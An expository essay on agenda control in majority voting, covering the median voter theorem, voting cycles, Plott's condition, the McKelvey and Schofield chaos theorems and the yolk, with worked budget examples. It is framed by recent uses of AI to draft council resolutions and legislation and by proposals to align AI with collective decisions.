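# Agenda control and chaos theorems in multidimensional voting, and what they imply for AI that sets agendas

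## Pairwise voting, policy spaces and the powers of an agenda setter

Agenda control is the power to shape a group's decision by choosing what the group votes on. The agenda setter may write the proposals, set their order, or decide which of them reach a vote. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, has two famous results on the subject. On a single issue with positions along one scale, majority voting favours the position of the voter in the middle. When a decision covers two or more issues, there is usually no stable middle position, and Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved in the 1970s that a series of majority votes can then, in most cases, lead from any policy to any other. Both results bear on AI because councils and parliaments have begun to use AI systems to draft and sort what they vote on, and some researchers want AI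 systems to take their goals from collective decisions.

### A council, a budget and three powers

In June 2026, for example, Mike Norris, the mayor of Palm Coast, Florida, emailed the city manager and the city attorney a seven-section "austerity resolution" that he acknowledged an AI system had largely drafted. According to FlaglerLive's *Palm Coast Mayor's Radical 'Austerity' Plan*, it ranked core services with police first and proposed freezing hiring outside public safety, merging departments, moving staff to a four-day week and cutting the hours of street lighting. The council agreed to consider the idea before its members had seen the text, and they were unimpressed when they did. Council member Theresa Pontieri, whose prepared remarks appear in FlaglerLive's *Why I Reject Mayor Norris's Flawed, AI-Generated Austerity Budget Proposal*, pointed out that finance and procurement had already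 merged, that the city already had the stormwater fee the draft called for, and that the council has no authority over staff working days.

Members who know their city can find the faults in a bad draft, but they were still arguing about the items in that draft. Drafting, or writing the proposals, is the first of three powers an agenda setter can have. The second is sequencing, which is fixing the order of the votes, and the third is filtering, which is deciding which proposals get a vote. Grofman's *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority* similarly distinguishes adding or deleting alternatives from changing the order of votes. It also discusses members who misreport their preferences, but that is a power of voters. Adding and deleting deserve separate names because a drafter has to come up with an option that nobody else has put forward, whereas someone who filters needs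 only a veto.

The AI's text for Norris also advised opening with core services, moving to the administrative cuts, and closing with a promise of no new taxes. The order of topics in a speech might persuade someone, but unlike the order of votes, it can't change the outcome without changing anyone's mind.

Whoever drafts a proposal also chooses what to bundle into it. In October 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, with no AI involved, voted separately on cuts to the mayor's budget. Indiana Public Media's *Tension between city council, mayor exposed in budget meeting* (2026) lists a $3 million cut to a housing fund and a $600,000 cut to sanitation among those that passed, while an unspecified $2.5 million cut to the general fund failed 5–2. If all of these had been in one resolution, members would have had to weigh the cuts they liked against the one they didn't, and we can't tell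 from the separate votes whether that resolution would have passed.

National and European parliaments now use AI for some of this work. In Kazakhstan, Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform* describes a system, with a database of more than 800,000 legal acts, that deputies used to help draft a child-safety bill with over 120 amendments. Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, the deputy who heads the parliament's AI lab, said that AI does not determine the substance of policy. The bill's co-author, however, credited the system with helping to develop measures such as mandatory parental controls on all platforms, which seem to be matters of substance. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* that European Parliament officials worry about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that don't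 exist. The Parliament's secretary-general wants members to draft and review laws themselves, but accepts that AI can help staff sort through thousands of amendments. This sorting becomes filtering if people stop reading the amendments that the software ranks last.

Political scientists also use the word "agenda" more broadly. Carpenter (2023), in *Agenda Democracy*, lists eight senses, from the menu of final options to what a community treats as common sense, and argues that studying menus alone misses much of how power works. Carpenter adds that an agenda in every sense leaves things out, which is not in itself undemocratic. The voting theorems concern agendas in the sense of menus.

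### Budgets as points on a map

The theory starts by turning decisions into geometry. Suppose a council has only two budget lines, police and parks. Every possible budget is then a point on a flat map, with millions for police along one axis and millions for parks along the other. The map is the policy space. Each member has an ideal point, the budget she likes best, and in the simplest model she judges everything else by distance. If her ideal point is $v$, she prefers budget $x$ to budget $y$ exactly when

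$$\lVert x - v \rVert < \lVert y - v \rVert .$$

A member who wants 30 for police and 6 for parks would prefer (32, 6), which is 2 away, to (30, 9), which is 3 away. Ranking budgets by distance is crude, because it treats a million too much as just as bad as a million too little, and a million for parks as mattering as much as a million for police. But it keeps each member's own preferences as orderly as they could be, so any instability comes from majority voting itself.

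One point on the map is the status quo, the policy that stays in force if a proposal fails. In a pairwise majority vote, members choose between two points, and the one with more votes wins. A policy that would win such a vote against every other policy is called a Condorcet winner.

With more than two options, a chamber needs a rule for reaching a decision through a series of votes. Under the amendment procedure, the first two options on the list face each other, the winner faces the third, and so on through the list. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) lists the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland, Switzerland and the US Congress among the users of this procedure. Many other European chambers, including those of France, Germany and Spain, use the successive procedure, in which members vote to accept or reject the options one at a time. A rejected option cannot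 return, and the first to win a majority is adopted.

### One axis: the median voter theorem

Borda, Condorcet and Laplace founded the theory of voting. According to *Voting*, an overview of the subject for economists, there was little further progress until the economist Duncan Black took it up in the 1940s. His best-known theorem covers decisions whose options lie along a single line.

Suppose five council members are voting only on the parks budget, and their ideal points are 2, 4, 6, 9 and 10 million. The median is 6. In a vote between 6 and any higher figure, say 7, the members at 2, 4 and 6 form a majority for 6, because moving to 7 takes the budget further above their ideal points. In a vote between 6 and any lower figure, the members at 6, 9 and 10 form a majority for 6. Since 6 beats every alternative, it is the Condorcet winner. The same argument works for any odd number $n$ of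 voters with median ideal point $m$. At least $(n+1)/2$ of them have ideal points at or below $m$, and they all prefer $m$ to anything above it. At least $(n+1)/2$ have ideal points at or above $m$, and they all prefer $m$ to anything below it. The proof needs only single-peaked preferences, meaning that on either side of her ideal point, each voter likes options less the further they lie from it. Exact distances don't matter. Vlek, in *Duncan Black*, states the 1948 result in these terms: if all preferences are single-peaked, the committee adopts the median motion.

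Under the amendment procedure, an agenda setter therefore gains nothing by choosing the order of votes if the median option is on the list. That option, 6 million, beats every alternative it faces, so it wins wherever it is placed in the order.

Filtering and drafting give the setter power even here. Suppose the status quo is 1 million and the setter allows only one alternative, 9 million. The median member, at 6 million, is 5 million from the status quo and 3 million from the proposal, so she votes with the two members above her. The proposal wins 3–2 in a fair vote, even though it is 3 million above the council's median.

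The successive procedure gives less protection. Bredereck and colleagues note that if members do not look ahead, a Condorcet winner is sure to win only if it is in one of the last two places on the list. Suppose three members want a low, a middle and a high budget, and the member who wants the middle budget prefers low to high. The middle budget is the Condorcet winner, but if it comes up first, only she prefers it to both of the others, so the chamber rejects it. Low then beats high 2–1.

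### Three options in a circle

Black's guarantee for the median voter no longer holds when options differ on more than one dimension, as *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) points out. The paper gives a weaker guarantee that, under certain conditions, nothing can beat the average voter's favourite if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. The smallest example of what can go wrong has three voters and three options.

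A three-member council has a surplus to spend on police, roads or a tax cut. The first member ranks them police, roads, tax cut; the second ranks them roads, tax cut, police; and the third ranks them tax cut, police, roads. A majority then prefers police to roads (the first and third members), roads to the tax cut (the first and second), and the tax cut to police (the second and third). This is a majority cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Black's theorem doesn't apply under any ordering of the options on a line, because voters with single-peaked preferences never rank the middle of three options last, and here each option is some member's last choice.

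Under the amendment procedure, with members who simply vote for what they prefer, the order settles everything.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police or roads | Police | Police or tax cut | Tax cut |
| Roads or tax cut | Roads | Roads or police | Police |
| Tax cut or police | Tax cut | Tax cut or roads | Roads |

In every row, the option that enters last wins, even though the voters, their preferences and the rule stay the same. An honest majority decides every vote.

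When members don't look ahead, an option can win under the amendment procedure in some order if and only if it is in the top cycle, the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside the set. Nicholas Miller proved this result, which Bredereck and colleagues restate. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only option in the top cycle, so reordering cannot change the outcome. The successive procedure gives a setter at least as much control, because any option that can win under the amendment procedure in some order can also win under the successive procedure in some order. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) credits this second result to Black and Miller.

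A computer can quickly find the right order for any real chamber if it has every voter's full ranking. The number of steps in Bredereck and colleagues' method grows in line with $nm^2 + m^3$ for $n$ voters and $m$ options. If the rankings have gaps, even working out which options could possibly win is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Bredereck and colleagues also found that successful reorderings were very rare when they tested their methods on real-world voting data.

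That last finding is reassuring about sequencing but much less so about drafting, because the setter in these tests could only reorder a fixed list. If the tax cut had not been an option in the surplus example, police would have beaten roads 2–1 whatever the order of voting. A setter who wanted roads could then draft the tax cut, pair it first with police, which it would beat, and then with roads, which would beat it. In many chambers the setter could not choose the order freely, since custom may require that the status quo go last, that the most extreme proposal go first, or that proposals come up in order of submission.

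This also depends on how members vote. A sincere voter supports whichever of the two current options she prefers and ignores later votes. In the first row of the table, the first member sincerely backs police over roads and ends up with the tax cut, her last choice.

A sophisticated voter works backwards from the final vote and supports the option that leads to the better outcome for her. The same member would back roads in the first vote, because roads would then beat the tax cut and she would get her second choice.

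Real legislators vote sincerely in some cases and insincerely in others. Bredereck and colleagues cite one study that found sophisticated voting in the US Congress and another that found successful insincere voting was very rare in the Norwegian parliament.

### Telling an AI to serve the vote

Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as people want it to, which raises the problem of whose wants should count. A procedural alignment target is the aim of making an AI serve the result of a fair process instead of a fixed list of values written by its developers. This aim appeals partly because it addresses the concentration of power over AI. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, object that a small number of people now make most of the consequential design choices in AI. They propose to make those choices collectively, using some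 rule to combine the conflicting preferences of the people affected. The aim also appeals as a way to handle disagreement. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that where people differ deeply over morals and politics, fair and transparent procedures are practically necessary to reconcile them. A list of values would have to take sides in those disputes, while a fair procedure gives the losing side some reason to accept the result.

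The cycle is a problem for this idea, and a worse one if the AI also helps set the agenda. Lazar and Manuali describe a project called *Generative Social Choice* in which GPT-4, a language model, wrote new statements based on participants' opinions and predicted which would attract more support than the participants' own. Of the people assigned a statement, 84% said it captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". But GPT-4 was still drafting the statements, and Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions.

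An instruction to carry out the majority's decision on the council's surplus could mean funding police, funding roads or cutting taxes, and it fits all three equally well until somebody fixes the order of the votes. If the outcome of a fair vote depends on the agenda, what are developers asking an AI to do when they tell it to serve the vote?

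## The chaos theorems of McKelvey and Schofield

The council's cycle over its surplus depended on one member's ranking. If the first member had ranked the tax cut above roads, the tax cut would have been a Condorcet winner. But between 1967 and 1979, Charles Plott, Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield showed that cycles are the normal case when the options are points in a policy space with two or more dimensions. A stable choice in such a space requires an almost perfect balance among the voters. Without that balance, a single majority cycle includes practically every policy, even some that every voter dislikes.

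### Plott's symmetry condition

In 1967 Plott worked out when a policy can survive every challenge. Miller's *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (2014) gives a version for two dimensions, where voters prefer the policy nearer their ideal point. Suppose the number of voters is odd and no two share an ideal point. Then a policy $x$ is a Condorcet winner if and only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that the two ideal points in each pair lie on a straight line through $x$, on opposite sides of $x$.

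Such a policy $x$ beats any rival $y$. Consider the line through $x$ perpendicular to the line joining $x$ and $y$. Because the pairs straddle $x$, fewer than half of the voters lie on $y$'s side of this line. The others are a majority, and they are all nearer to $x$ than to $y$. This is the median voter argument again, but it now has to hold in every direction at once.

To see why the pairing is necessary, call a line a median line if no more than half of the voters lie on each side of it. With an odd number of voters, there is exactly one median line in each direction. If a median line does not pass through $x$, the point on that line closest to $x$ beats $x$, because every voter on the line or on the far side of it from $x$ is nearer to that point, and those voters are a majority. So $x$ is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it, and that requires the pairing.

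Plott's own version covers smooth preferences in any number of dimensions, including preferences that are not based on distance. It requires the two members of each pair to want to move away from $x$ in exactly opposite directions.

Suppose a council of five votes on police and parks. Each policy is a pair (police, parks) giving the changes from last year's spending in millions, so negative numbers are cuts. One member wants no change, (0, 0), and the other four have ideal points at (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, −10). Plott's condition holds, and (0, 0) beats every other policy. If the member at (0, 10) then decides that police should have 2 million more, her ideal point moves to (2, 10), and the proposal (1, −0.1) beats (0, 0) by 3–2. Her squared distance from the policy falls from 104 to 103.01, that of the member at (0, −10) falls from 100 to 99.01, and that of the member at (10,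 0) falls from 100 to 81.01. After her change of mind, no policy is a Condorcet winner.

A much smaller shift would have had the same effect, though the winning proposal would have had to lie closer to (0, 0). Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, asks when an unbeaten policy can survive small shifts of this kind. Under simple majority rule, this is possible only in one dimension if the number of voters is odd, but also in two if it is even. For example, if four voters sit at the corners of a four-sided figure, the point where the diagonals cross is unbeaten, and it moves with the voters when they shift slightly. This stability is weaker because some rival policies tie with the unbeaten one.

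The difficulty remains in a large electorate. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended Plott's condition to a continuous spread of voters. For any range of directions, the share of voters who want to move the policy in those directions must equal the share who want to move it in the opposite directions. Voters spread evenly over a disc meet this condition at its centre, but most distributions don't meet it anywhere.

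### McKelvey's theorem for voters who judge by distance

Plott's result left open what happens when the balance fails. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that the resulting cycle is not limited to a few policies near the middle, unlike the earlier cycle among the three uses of the surplus.

Here is the theorem for an odd number of voters. Let the policy space be all of $\mathbb{R}^m$ with $m \geq 2$, and let there be at least three voters, each of whom prefers nearer policies and votes sincerely. If there is no Condorcet winner, then for any two policies $x$ and $y$ there is a finite sequence

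$$x = \theta_0,\ \theta_1,\ \ldots,\ \theta_N = y$$

in which each $\theta_k$ beats $\theta_{k-1}$ in a majority vote. An agenda setter who puts the proposals forward in this order can therefore start from $x$ and finish at $y$. The destination can even be Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other policy would be better for at least one voter and worse for none.

Chaos can arise with only three voters. Suppose a council is setting the police and parks budgets. Member A wants no change to either, (0, 0), member B wants 4 million more for police, (4, 0), and member C wants 4 million more for parks, (0, 4). These ideal points don't lie on one line, so Plott's condition fails. The status quo is a plan to add 1 million to each budget, (1, 1), which is a reasonable compromise. An agenda setter makes four proposals under the amendment procedure. The table shows the squared distance from each member's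 ideal point to each policy, and members prefer policies with smaller distances.

| Policy | A | B | C | Votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (1, 1) | 2.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | |
| (2.9, 2.9) | 16.82 | 9.62 | 9.62 | B and C |
| (2.9, −2.8) | 16.25 | 9.05 | 54.65 | A and B |
| (−2.8, −2.8) | 15.68 | 54.08 | 54.08 | A and C |
| (6.7, 6.7) | 89.78 | 52.18 | 52.18 | B and C |

Every proposal wins 2–1. The council ends up adding 13.4 million in total, although no member wanted to add more than 4 million. A's squared distance rises from 2 to 89.78, and B's and C's each rise from 10 to 52.18. All three would now vote to go back to (1, 1), so the five policies form a majority cycle.

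The members made no mistake in any single vote. Each vote gave two members a small gain and the third a large loss, and the result of a majority vote depends on how many members gain, regardless of how much. In the second vote, A and B each gained 0.57 while C lost 45.03. In the third, A and C each gained 0.57 while B lost 45.03. Each member lost in turn, and a single loss was enough to erase all of that member's gains.

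An agenda setter is unlikely to aim for (6.7, 6.7), since it suits nobody. It is more worrying if she aims for her own ideal point. Suppose A sets the agenda and wants (0, 0). If she proposes it immediately, she loses 2–1, because B and C are both nearer to (1, 1). So she first proposes (0, 1), which cancels only the police increase. C votes with her, since his squared distance falls from 10 to 9. Then she proposes (0, 0), which also cancels the parks increase, and B votes with her, since his squared distance falls from 17 to 16. A gets her ideal point in two votes, which would look to a spectator like ordinary budget amendments.

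### How reflection produces a winning proposal

Each of the four proposals in the table is the current policy reflected across the line through two voters' ideal points, then moved slightly toward that line. Every point on the line is equally far from the policy and its reflection, so both voters are indifferent between the two. The small move toward the line brings the proposal closer to both voters' ideal points, so both vote for it.

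The line through B and C contains the plans that add 4 million in total. The mirror image of (1, 1) across it is (3, 3), and the setter proposes (2.9, 2.9). The mirror image of (2.9, 2.9) across the horizontal axis, which runs through A and B, is (2.9, −2.9), so the setter proposes (2.9, −2.8). The mirror image of that plan across the vertical axis, which runs through A and C, is (−2.9, −2.8), so the setter proposes (−2.8, −2.8). The setter then uses the line through B and C again. The mirror image of (−2.8, −2.8) across it is (6.8, 6.8), and the setter proposes (6.7, 6.7).

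The last three reflections would have taken a policy $(a, a)$ to $(a+4, a+4)$ without the small adjustments, which reduce the increase to 3.8 million in each budget per round of three votes. The next round would end at (10.5, 10.5) and the one after that at (14.3, 14.3), and a majority would support every step.

The method also works for larger groups if the setter uses median lines. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, an informal guide to McKelvey's proof, gives an example with five voters. A line through two of them leaves a third on the far side, and a proposal across that line wins the votes of all three.

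The proof that repeated reflections can reach any point is short in two dimensions, and the version here follows the same route as Miller's. When no policy is a Condorcet winner, the median lines don't all meet at one point, and some three of them form a triangle. Draw the circle that just touches the three sides from inside, with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Suppose the current policy $x$ is on the same side of one of these lines as $c$, at a distance $h$ from it. If $x'$ is the mirror image of $x$ across that line, then

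$$\lVert x' - c \rVert^2 = \lVert x - c \rVert^2 + 4rh .$$

So the reflection moves the policy away from $c$. Wherever $x$ is, its distances to the three lines average exactly $r$, if each is weighted by the length of the triangle's side on that line and counted as negative when $x$ and $c$ are on opposite sides of it. At least one of the lines therefore has $x$ on the same side as $c$ with $h$ no smaller than $r$. By choosing that line in each vote, the setter can add at least $4r^2$ to the squared distance from $c$, less an adjustment as small as she likes. In the three-member example $r$ is about 1.17, so she can add about 5.5 in each vote.

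The setter can thus move the policy as far out as she wants in a finite number of votes. Once the policy is farther from every voter than her real target is, she proposes the target and it wins unanimously. In three or more dimensions, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts replace lines.

If Plott's condition holds, every median line passes through one point, so $r$ in the formula is zero and reflection no longer moves the policy outwards. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, use reflections to move the policy inwards instead. They prove that a sequence of majority votes leads to the unbeaten policy from every other starting point. They assume an even number of voters, at least four, who judge policies by distance, and exactly one unbeaten policy, which lies inside the policy space and away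 from every ideal point. Some rivals tie with that policy, so it may not win from everywhere in one vote. But the lines joining the paired voters all cross at the unbeaten policy, and proposals just short of each mirror image spiral in towards it.

### Schofield's theorem and small steps

Each proposal in the table is far from the one before, and McKelvey's method depends on these jumps. If the setter tried to get from (1, 1) to (2.9, 2.9) in tiny amendments, B and C would approve each one until the policy reached (2, 2), on the line between them. The next amendment, to (2.1, 2.1), would raise the squared distance of both from 8 to 8.02, so they would vote against it. They would approve a single jump from (1, 1) to (2.9, 2.9) because they compare only those two points, and the second is closer to both of them.

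Schofield (1978), in *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games*, dealt with the case of continuous change. Suppose each voter $i$ has a smooth utility function $u_i$ on a policy space of at least two dimensions. Utility is a number that is higher for policies the voter likes more, and its gradient $\nabla u_i(x)$ points in the direction in which it rises fastest. A small move from $x$ in direction $v$ has majority support if $\nabla u_i(x) \cdot v > 0$ for more than half of the voters. Schofield's condition concerns whether moves with majority support can cancel out, so that for some such directions $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ and positive numbers $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_k$,

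$$\lambda_1 v_1 + \cdots + \lambda_k v_k = 0 .$$

If they can, there is a neighbourhood of $x$ in which a continuous path leads from any policy to any other. A majority approves of each stretch of the path, though it may be a different majority from one stretch to the next.

The condition holds at (1, 1) in the three-member example. B and C approve a small equal increase in both budgets. A and B approve a small cut to parks, and A and C approve a small cut to police. If the council adds 0.1 million to both budgets, then cuts 0.1 million from parks and then 0.1 million from police, it returns to (1, 1) after three votes, each with a 2–1 majority. Matthews's doctoral thesis (1978) gives a closely related condition, under which voting cycles around a policy if every direction of change from it loses to some other direction.

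Schofield's theorem is local, which writers tend to miss when they speak of a single "McKelvey–Schofield theorem". Miller points out that the two results are often confused, and that in two dimensions a continuous path stays essentially within the Pareto set, the set of policies from which no change would help someone without hurting someone else. For A, B and C, this set is the triangle between their ideal points. Reaching the disastrous policy at (6.7, 6.7) therefore takes large jumps. If a council's rules or habits allow only small amendments to a two-line budget, a setter can still lead it through a cycle of budgets, but not far outside the range its members want.

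More dimensions weaken this protection. McKelvey and Schofield, in *Structural Instability of the Core*, set out how many it takes. The core is the set of policies that no other policy can beat. For a rule under which any $q$ of the $n$ voters can decide, they define an "instability dimension" $w^*$ and bound it by

$$2 \leq w^* \leq 2q - n + 1 .$$

For simple majority rule with an odd number of voters, $q = (n+1)/2$. The upper bound is then also 2, so $w^* = 2$. Their results for that case follow. In them, "almost always" means that any exception disappears after some arbitrarily small change in preferences.

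| Dimensions | Result for an odd number of voters |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | The core is almost always empty, if the policy space has no boundary |
| 3 or more | The core is almost always empty even if there is a boundary, and policies with local cycles lie arbitrarily close to every policy |
| 4 or more | The policies with local cycles also form one connected region |

In the connected case, continuous majority-approved paths can run almost anywhere. For an even number of voters, the bound on $w^*$ is 3, so each of these thresholds could be one dimension higher. Boundaries matter for real budgets because a council cannot spend a negative amount, and a path that needs a deep cut may reach the boundary of the policy space.

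*Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model* (Banks, 1995) showed that Schofield's and McKelvey's proofs of the dimensions at which the core disappears were incorrect. Saari then found the exact values by a different method. For simple majority rule, they match the old bound. A core that survives small changes in preferences exists only in one dimension when the number of voters is odd, and in at most two when it is even. The old bound fails for some rules that require large supermajorities, such as 30 votes out of 35. Saari's values concern the existence of a core, not the thresholds for local cycles. Those thresholds appeared alongside the faulty proof, so it seems wise to put less weight on them.

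None of this affects McKelvey's 1976 theorem, which assumes that there is no Condorcet winner rather than deriving this from the number of dimensions. One can check that assumption directly in any particular case, as with the three ideal points above.

### McKelvey's general theorem

The assumption that voters judge policies by their distance from an ideal point is strong, and it could be the source of the instability. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) drops most of this assumption. It requires only that voters have continuous utility functions and that no two voters rank all the policies in any small region the same way. In a policy space of several dimensions, virtually all policies then belong to the same cycle, so a path of majority votes leads from almost any policy to almost any other. Exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions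 to hold along the boundary of the cycle.

The 1979 theorem also extends beyond simple majority rule to any strong simple game, which is a voting rule that gives exactly one camp the power to decide however the voters split into two. Examples include simple majority rule with an odd number of voters and majority voting by shareholders who hold different numbers of votes, provided that ties are impossible.

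The condition about local coincidence excludes one natural kind of preference. Suppose A, B and C measure distance by adding the difference on police to the difference on parks. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, shows that with such "city-block" preferences in two dimensions, taking the median on each axis separately gives a Condorcet winner. For A, B and C that is (0, 0). B and C are each 4 away from it, so a proposal they both preferred would have to be less than 4 from each of their ideal points. No such proposal exists, because those points are 8 apart by this measure.

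McKelvey's theorem does not apply to city-block voters because their preferences coincide locally. Around (5, 5), all three members want to cut both budgets and value a million on one exactly as much as a million on the other, so they rank nearby plans identically. This narrow exception shows that the result depends on how people trade one issue off against another as well as on the number of issues.

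McKelvey also concluded that the transitive closure of the majority relation gives a council no guidance when almost every policy leads to almost every other. The transitive closure ranks policies by whether a chain of majority votes leads from one to another, so in this case nearly all of them tie.

### A path exists, but somebody has to find it

Many readers took these theorems as a description of politics. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report that the observation "anything can happen" led some authors to doubt that a science of politics was possible, while others were more optimistic. McKelvey and Schofield proved only that certain paths exist, and the pessimistic reading goes well beyond that.

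Neither McKelvey nor Schofield proved that majority decisions drift at random. Their theorems attach no probabilities to proposals and assume nothing about who makes them or why. Nor do they imply that bad outcomes are more likely than good ones. If majority votes can lead from (1, 1) to (6.7, 6.7), they can also lead back, in this case by a single unanimous vote. The 1976 theorem therefore gives no more reason to expect an absurd budget from a council than a moderate one.

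It also doesn't follow that every agenda setter can follow the path. In the example, the setter had to be the only person making proposals. A motion to restore the original plan would have won 2–1 after the second vote and 3–0 after the third or fourth. Any member with the right to make that motion could have ended the manoeuvre, and the members had good reason to do so.

The voters have to behave predictably too. Miller describes McKelvey's setter as someone who knows all the voters' preferences and can rely on them to vote accordingly. Voters who look ahead to the later votes may reject the first proposal even though it offers them a small gain. The setter also needs to know their preferences fairly exactly. Suppose B wants 3.8 million more for police, not 4 million. His squared distance is then 8.84 from (1, 1) and 9.22 from the first proposal, (2.9, 2.9), so he votes against the proposal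 and it fails.

A cautious setter could propose (2.5, 2.5) instead, which B would support as long as he wanted more than 3.5 million for police. This leaves more room for error but moves the policy a shorter distance, so the setter would probably need more votes to reach a distant target. Each extra vote gives the members another chance to notice what the setter is doing.

I'm wary of dismissing the theorems as mere existence results. When voters prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal point and the setter knows those points, McKelvey's proof also shows how to construct the agenda, using only school geometry.

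The word "chaos" has added to the confusion. In dynamical systems, chaos usually means that a fixed rule determines each state from the one before, while tiny differences in the starting point grow into large ones, as in weather models. Majority voting has no such rule. Infinitely many policies beat (1, 1), and which of them comes next depends on what somebody proposes. Schofield (2015), in *Climate Change, Collapse and Social Choice Theory*, acknowledges the usual meaning but adopts another, in which a process is chaotic if its path can wander anywhere.

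The two ideas are somewhat related. Schofield notes that Li and Yorke, in an early mathematical study of chaos, also found that almost any position could lead to almost any other. A paper by Richards on voting cycles, cited in *Statistical mechanics of voting*, borrows the phrase "period three implies chaos" from that literature. But a setter who leads a council from (1, 1) to her own ideal point is carrying out a plan that does not rely on sensitivity to initial conditions.

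The sensitivity of these results to small changes in preferences does look troubling. When the five-member council met Plott's condition exactly, (0, 0) beat everything, but after one member changed her mind by 2 million, McKelvey's theorem applied in full. It would be odd if such a small change gave an agenda setter unlimited power, and the length of the path the setter needs does change gradually. Feld, Grofman and Miller show this in *Limits on Agenda Control* using the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches every median line. They find that a setter has less room to move a group the closer the group comes to Plott's balance.

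## How far an agenda setter can move a real group

McKelvey's proof sets no limit on the number of votes an agenda setter might need, and no real council would sit through a hundred amendments to one budget. In practice, her power depends on how far a single vote can move the policy, which varies widely between groups. She also has to find the right sequence of proposals, and the members have to vote as the theory assumes.

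### The yolk

The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. For an odd number of voters who prefer policies nearer their own ideal points, its centre $c$ is the closest thing the group has to a middle position, and its radius $r$ measures how far the group is from having a Condorcet winner.

With three voters, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of their ideal points. Members A, B and C of the earlier council, at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), have a yolk centred at (1.17, 1.17) with a radius of 1.17.

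*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) uses the yolk to derive a limit on what a setter can do in one vote. A winning proposal can lie at most $2r$ further from the yolk's center $c$ than the policy it replaces, where $r$ is the yolk's radius.

To see why, suppose $y$ beats $x$. Then a majority of voters lie on $y$'s side of the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining $x$ and $y$. The median line $M$ parallel to this bisector must also lie on $y$'s side, since otherwise more than half of the voters would be on one side of $M$. So $y$ lies between $x$ and $x'$, the mirror image of $x$ across $M$.

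No point between $x$ and $x'$ is further from $c$ than both ends are. Reflection preserves distances, so $x'$ is as far from $c$ as $x$ is from $c'$, the mirror image of $c$ across $M$. Because $M$ touches the yolk, $c$ is at most $r$ from $M$, and $c'$ is at most $2r$ from $c$. Therefore

$$\lVert y - c \rVert \leq \lVert x - c \rVert + 2r ,$$

and after $k$ votes the policy can be at most $2kr$ further from $c$ than where it began.

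In the earlier example, the setter moved the policy of the council of A, B and C from (1, 1) to (6.7, 6.7) in four votes. The starting policy is 0.24 from the centre of the yolk, and the final policy is 7.82 from it. Each vote can add at most 2.34 to that distance, so three votes could have taken the policy no further out than 7.27, and any setter would have needed at least four.

The bound also implies that a larger yolk gives the setter more freedom. The abstract of the 1989 paper states the opposite, calling the feasibility of agenda control "inversely related to the size of the yolk", but the propositions in the body of the paper agree with the derivation above.

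The earlier five-member council better shows how gradual the effect is. It lost its Condorcet winner at (0, 0) when one member's ideal point moved from (0, 10) to (2, 10), but the resulting yolk has a radius of only about 0.5, so one vote can take the policy at most 1 million further from the centre. If the member at (10, 0) controls the agenda, she needs at least ten votes to move the policy from (0, 0) to her own ideal point. If the other member's ideal point had moved by 0.2 million instead of 2 million, the agenda setter would have needed about a hundred votes.

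A three-member council has much less protection. The ideal points of A, B and C all lie within 3.1 million of the centre, and one vote can move the policy 2.3 million outwards. In the earlier example, A needed only two votes to get from (1, 1) to her own ideal point. A setter usually wants a policy that suits her, and such policies tend to lie among the other members' ideal points. The bound therefore matters less to her than to someone aiming for an absurd budget far outside them.

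Feld and colleagues prove that a setter needs at most two votes to reach any policy closer to $c$ than the status quo is, whatever the size of the yolk. If the status quo is more than $2r$ from $c$, she can propose $c$ and win in one vote.

The setter has to make large changes to move the policy outwards. To gain anything close to $2r$, she has to make it jump from one side of the group to the other, as in the four-vote example. A rule or habit against large changes therefore limits her severely. Feld and colleagues work out a case in which the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may differ from the current policy by more than 6.

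| Current distance from the centre | Furthest distance after one vote | Outward gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 6.08 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 10.58 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 30.20 | 0.20 |

The true limits can be tighter than the bound, because the bound depends only on the centre and radius of the yolk, not on where the individual voters are. For three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the bound allows a setter to get from the centre to a point just under $4r$ away in two votes, but Feld and colleagues find that she needs at least three.

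### Large electorates

Tovey (1991), in *The Instability of Instability*, studies how the yolk changes as a group grows, which matters for parliaments with hundreds of members and referendums with millions of voters. He treats the voters as a random sample from an underlying distribution of ideal points. As the sample grows, the radius of its yolk approaches the yolk radius of the distribution itself. His proof requires technical conditions that he describes as somewhat stronger than he would like.

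Tovey calls a distribution centred if there is some point $z$ such that every line that misses $z$ leaves less than half of the population on the side away from $z$. The yolk of such a distribution is a single point. The bell-shaped normal distribution is centred, and so is a population spread evenly over a rectangle or an ellipse. As more voters are drawn from a centred distribution, their yolk shrinks towards a point, and the setter needs more and more votes to cover the same distance.

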